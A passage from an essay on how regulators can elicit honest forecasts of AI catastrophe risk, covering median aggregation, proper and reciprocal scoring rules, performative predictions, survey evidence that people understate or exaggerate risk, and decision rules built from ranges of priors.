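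The theorem also concerns the result a person wants, which may differ from what they believe. Suppose three forecasters believe 3%, 5% and 20%, and the regulator uses k = 10. The median is 5%, so the regulator does not restrict. If the forecaster who believes 5% has k = 100, they want restriction, and they can get it by reporting 50%, which raises the median to 20%. The median protects against such lies only when the forecasters and the regulator agree on k. In a majority vote on whether to restrict, forecasters would at least state their preferences openly.

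The median also discards information. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) shows that the average does better than the median when participants' information is uniformly distributed and the organiser chooses the best set of permitted reports. Choosing that set requires the organiser to know a good deal about the participants.

### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 if they report 10% and 0.73 if they report 90%.

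Payments for accurate forecasts of AI catastrophe may come too late to matter, since a forecast about 2100 can't be scored before today's decisions are made. The problem is worse for extinction, because forecasters could be scored only if humanity survived. A forecast of 0% always scores best in that case, so the scoring rule would reward reporting zero whatever they believed.

A forecast can also change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the usual assumption that it can't to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing harm if it is released and 2% if it is restricted, and the regulator restricts it whenever the forecast is above 9.1%. Any forecast above 9.1% leads to restriction, which makes the true chance 2%, and any other forecast leads to release, which makes it 20%,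 so no forecast can be accurate. Under the squared penalty, the forecaster does best by forecasting slightly more than 9.1%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows more generally that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events with their predictions, and proposes a class of rules that avoids this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, look for forecasts that remain accurate after the forecaster announces them. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules whose best-scoring forecasts come arbitrarily close to such a forecast if the forecast's influence is bounded. In the example, no such forecast exists, and a better approach is to ask for two forecasts, one for each action, although only one can ever be scored.

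Another partial remedy is to score people on short-range questions. That shows who forecasts well and gives everyone a reason to be careful, but a forecaster could answer those questions honestly and still exaggerate the risk for 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) acknowledges that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts is slow and that good short-range proxies are hard to find. It proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's judgments.

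The 2022 tournament used this method, reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested it on questions with known answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those paid under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, whereas if everyone expects exaggeration, the best strategy is to predict exaggerated answers.

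The reward may also be too small to deter exaggeration. If a $1,000 prize shrinks by the square of the gap between a person's answer and the others' answers, someone who expects the others to say 10% and says 90% gives up $640. Someone who thinks exaggerating might help prevent a catastrophe could consider that cheap.

### Evidence of misreporting

Critics accuse AI companies of dramatising the danger. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the companies recruit certain people. Others object to the claims without questioning motives. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Exaggeration is hard to detect if nobody can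 test the claim.

Guerrero-Saade's explanation is plausible for a company's public statements but fits some individuals poorly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety. Giving up his job is better evidence of sincerity than a statement that required no sacrifice, but it isn't evidence that his view is correct.

The opposite charge is that commercial interest pushes estimates down, because a developer that publishes a high figure invites restrictions on its own products. The incentive is real, but showing that it affected a particular forecast would require evidence that the forecaster privately held a higher one. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, but a critic could explain it as marketing, and critics who are free to choose the motive can explain away any estimate.

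Comparing anonymous answers with public ones should be more informative. In 2021, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered a survey whose published results did not name them. Their median probability was 20% that the future will be drastically worse because of too little technical safety research, and 30% that this will happen because AI systems don't do what their operators intended. These answers were higher than most of the roughly 15 earlier estimates one reader had collected, as one would expect if people understate the risk in public. Another participant in the discussion said they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for the early arrival of powerful AI when talking to people likely to be put off by high ones.

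However, earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. Another survey of a similar community at about the same time gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Among respondents who named an employer, about 19% in the first survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 2% in the second, and the institute's staff gave much higher estimates than other groups. The questions also differed, and the second survey offered many more answer options below 10% than above 90%. The comparison can't separate the effect of public caution from these other differences. A better test would randomly assign people to answer the same question either anonymously or under their own names.

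A regulator can't tell from a forecaster's estimate alone whether they are misstating the danger to get the policy they want. Honest forecasters also usually want the policy their estimate supports, whether that is restricting AI or leaving it alone. The regulator can still check whether the forecaster's reasons hold up and whether their answers to related questions are consistent.

### Reducing the incentive

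Slightly misstating a prior doesn't change a decision that every credible prior supports. If priors range from 0.38% to 50%, everyone restricts when k times the likelihood ratio is above 262. Suppose k = 100 and a test result has a likelihood ratio of 10, for a product of 1,000. Someone whose prior is 10% gains nothing by reporting 5% or 20%. To put the decision in dispute, someone would have to report a prior below 0.1% and persuade the regulator that it was credible.

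Near the edge of the disputed band, people again have an incentive to misreport their priors. If the product were 300, lowering the bottom of the range from 0.38% to 0.33% would reopen the dispute. A regulator can require a margin, for example by treating a decision to restrict as settled only when the product is above 1,000. But a wider margin leaves more cases to some other rule, and people can still gain by misreporting in those cases.

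It also helps to set the range before anyone knows which decision it will affect, and to build it from group medians. The 0.38% is the median estimate of 89 superforecasters, so no single forecaster could have moved it far. The 50% is one person's public estimate, but the midpoint rule gives it as much influence as the whole group of superforecasters. If the top of the range were instead the 25% median from the existential-security summit, the midpoint would fall from 25.2% to 12.7%, and the cost ratio above which a regulator restricts an untested system would rise from 3.0 to 6.9.
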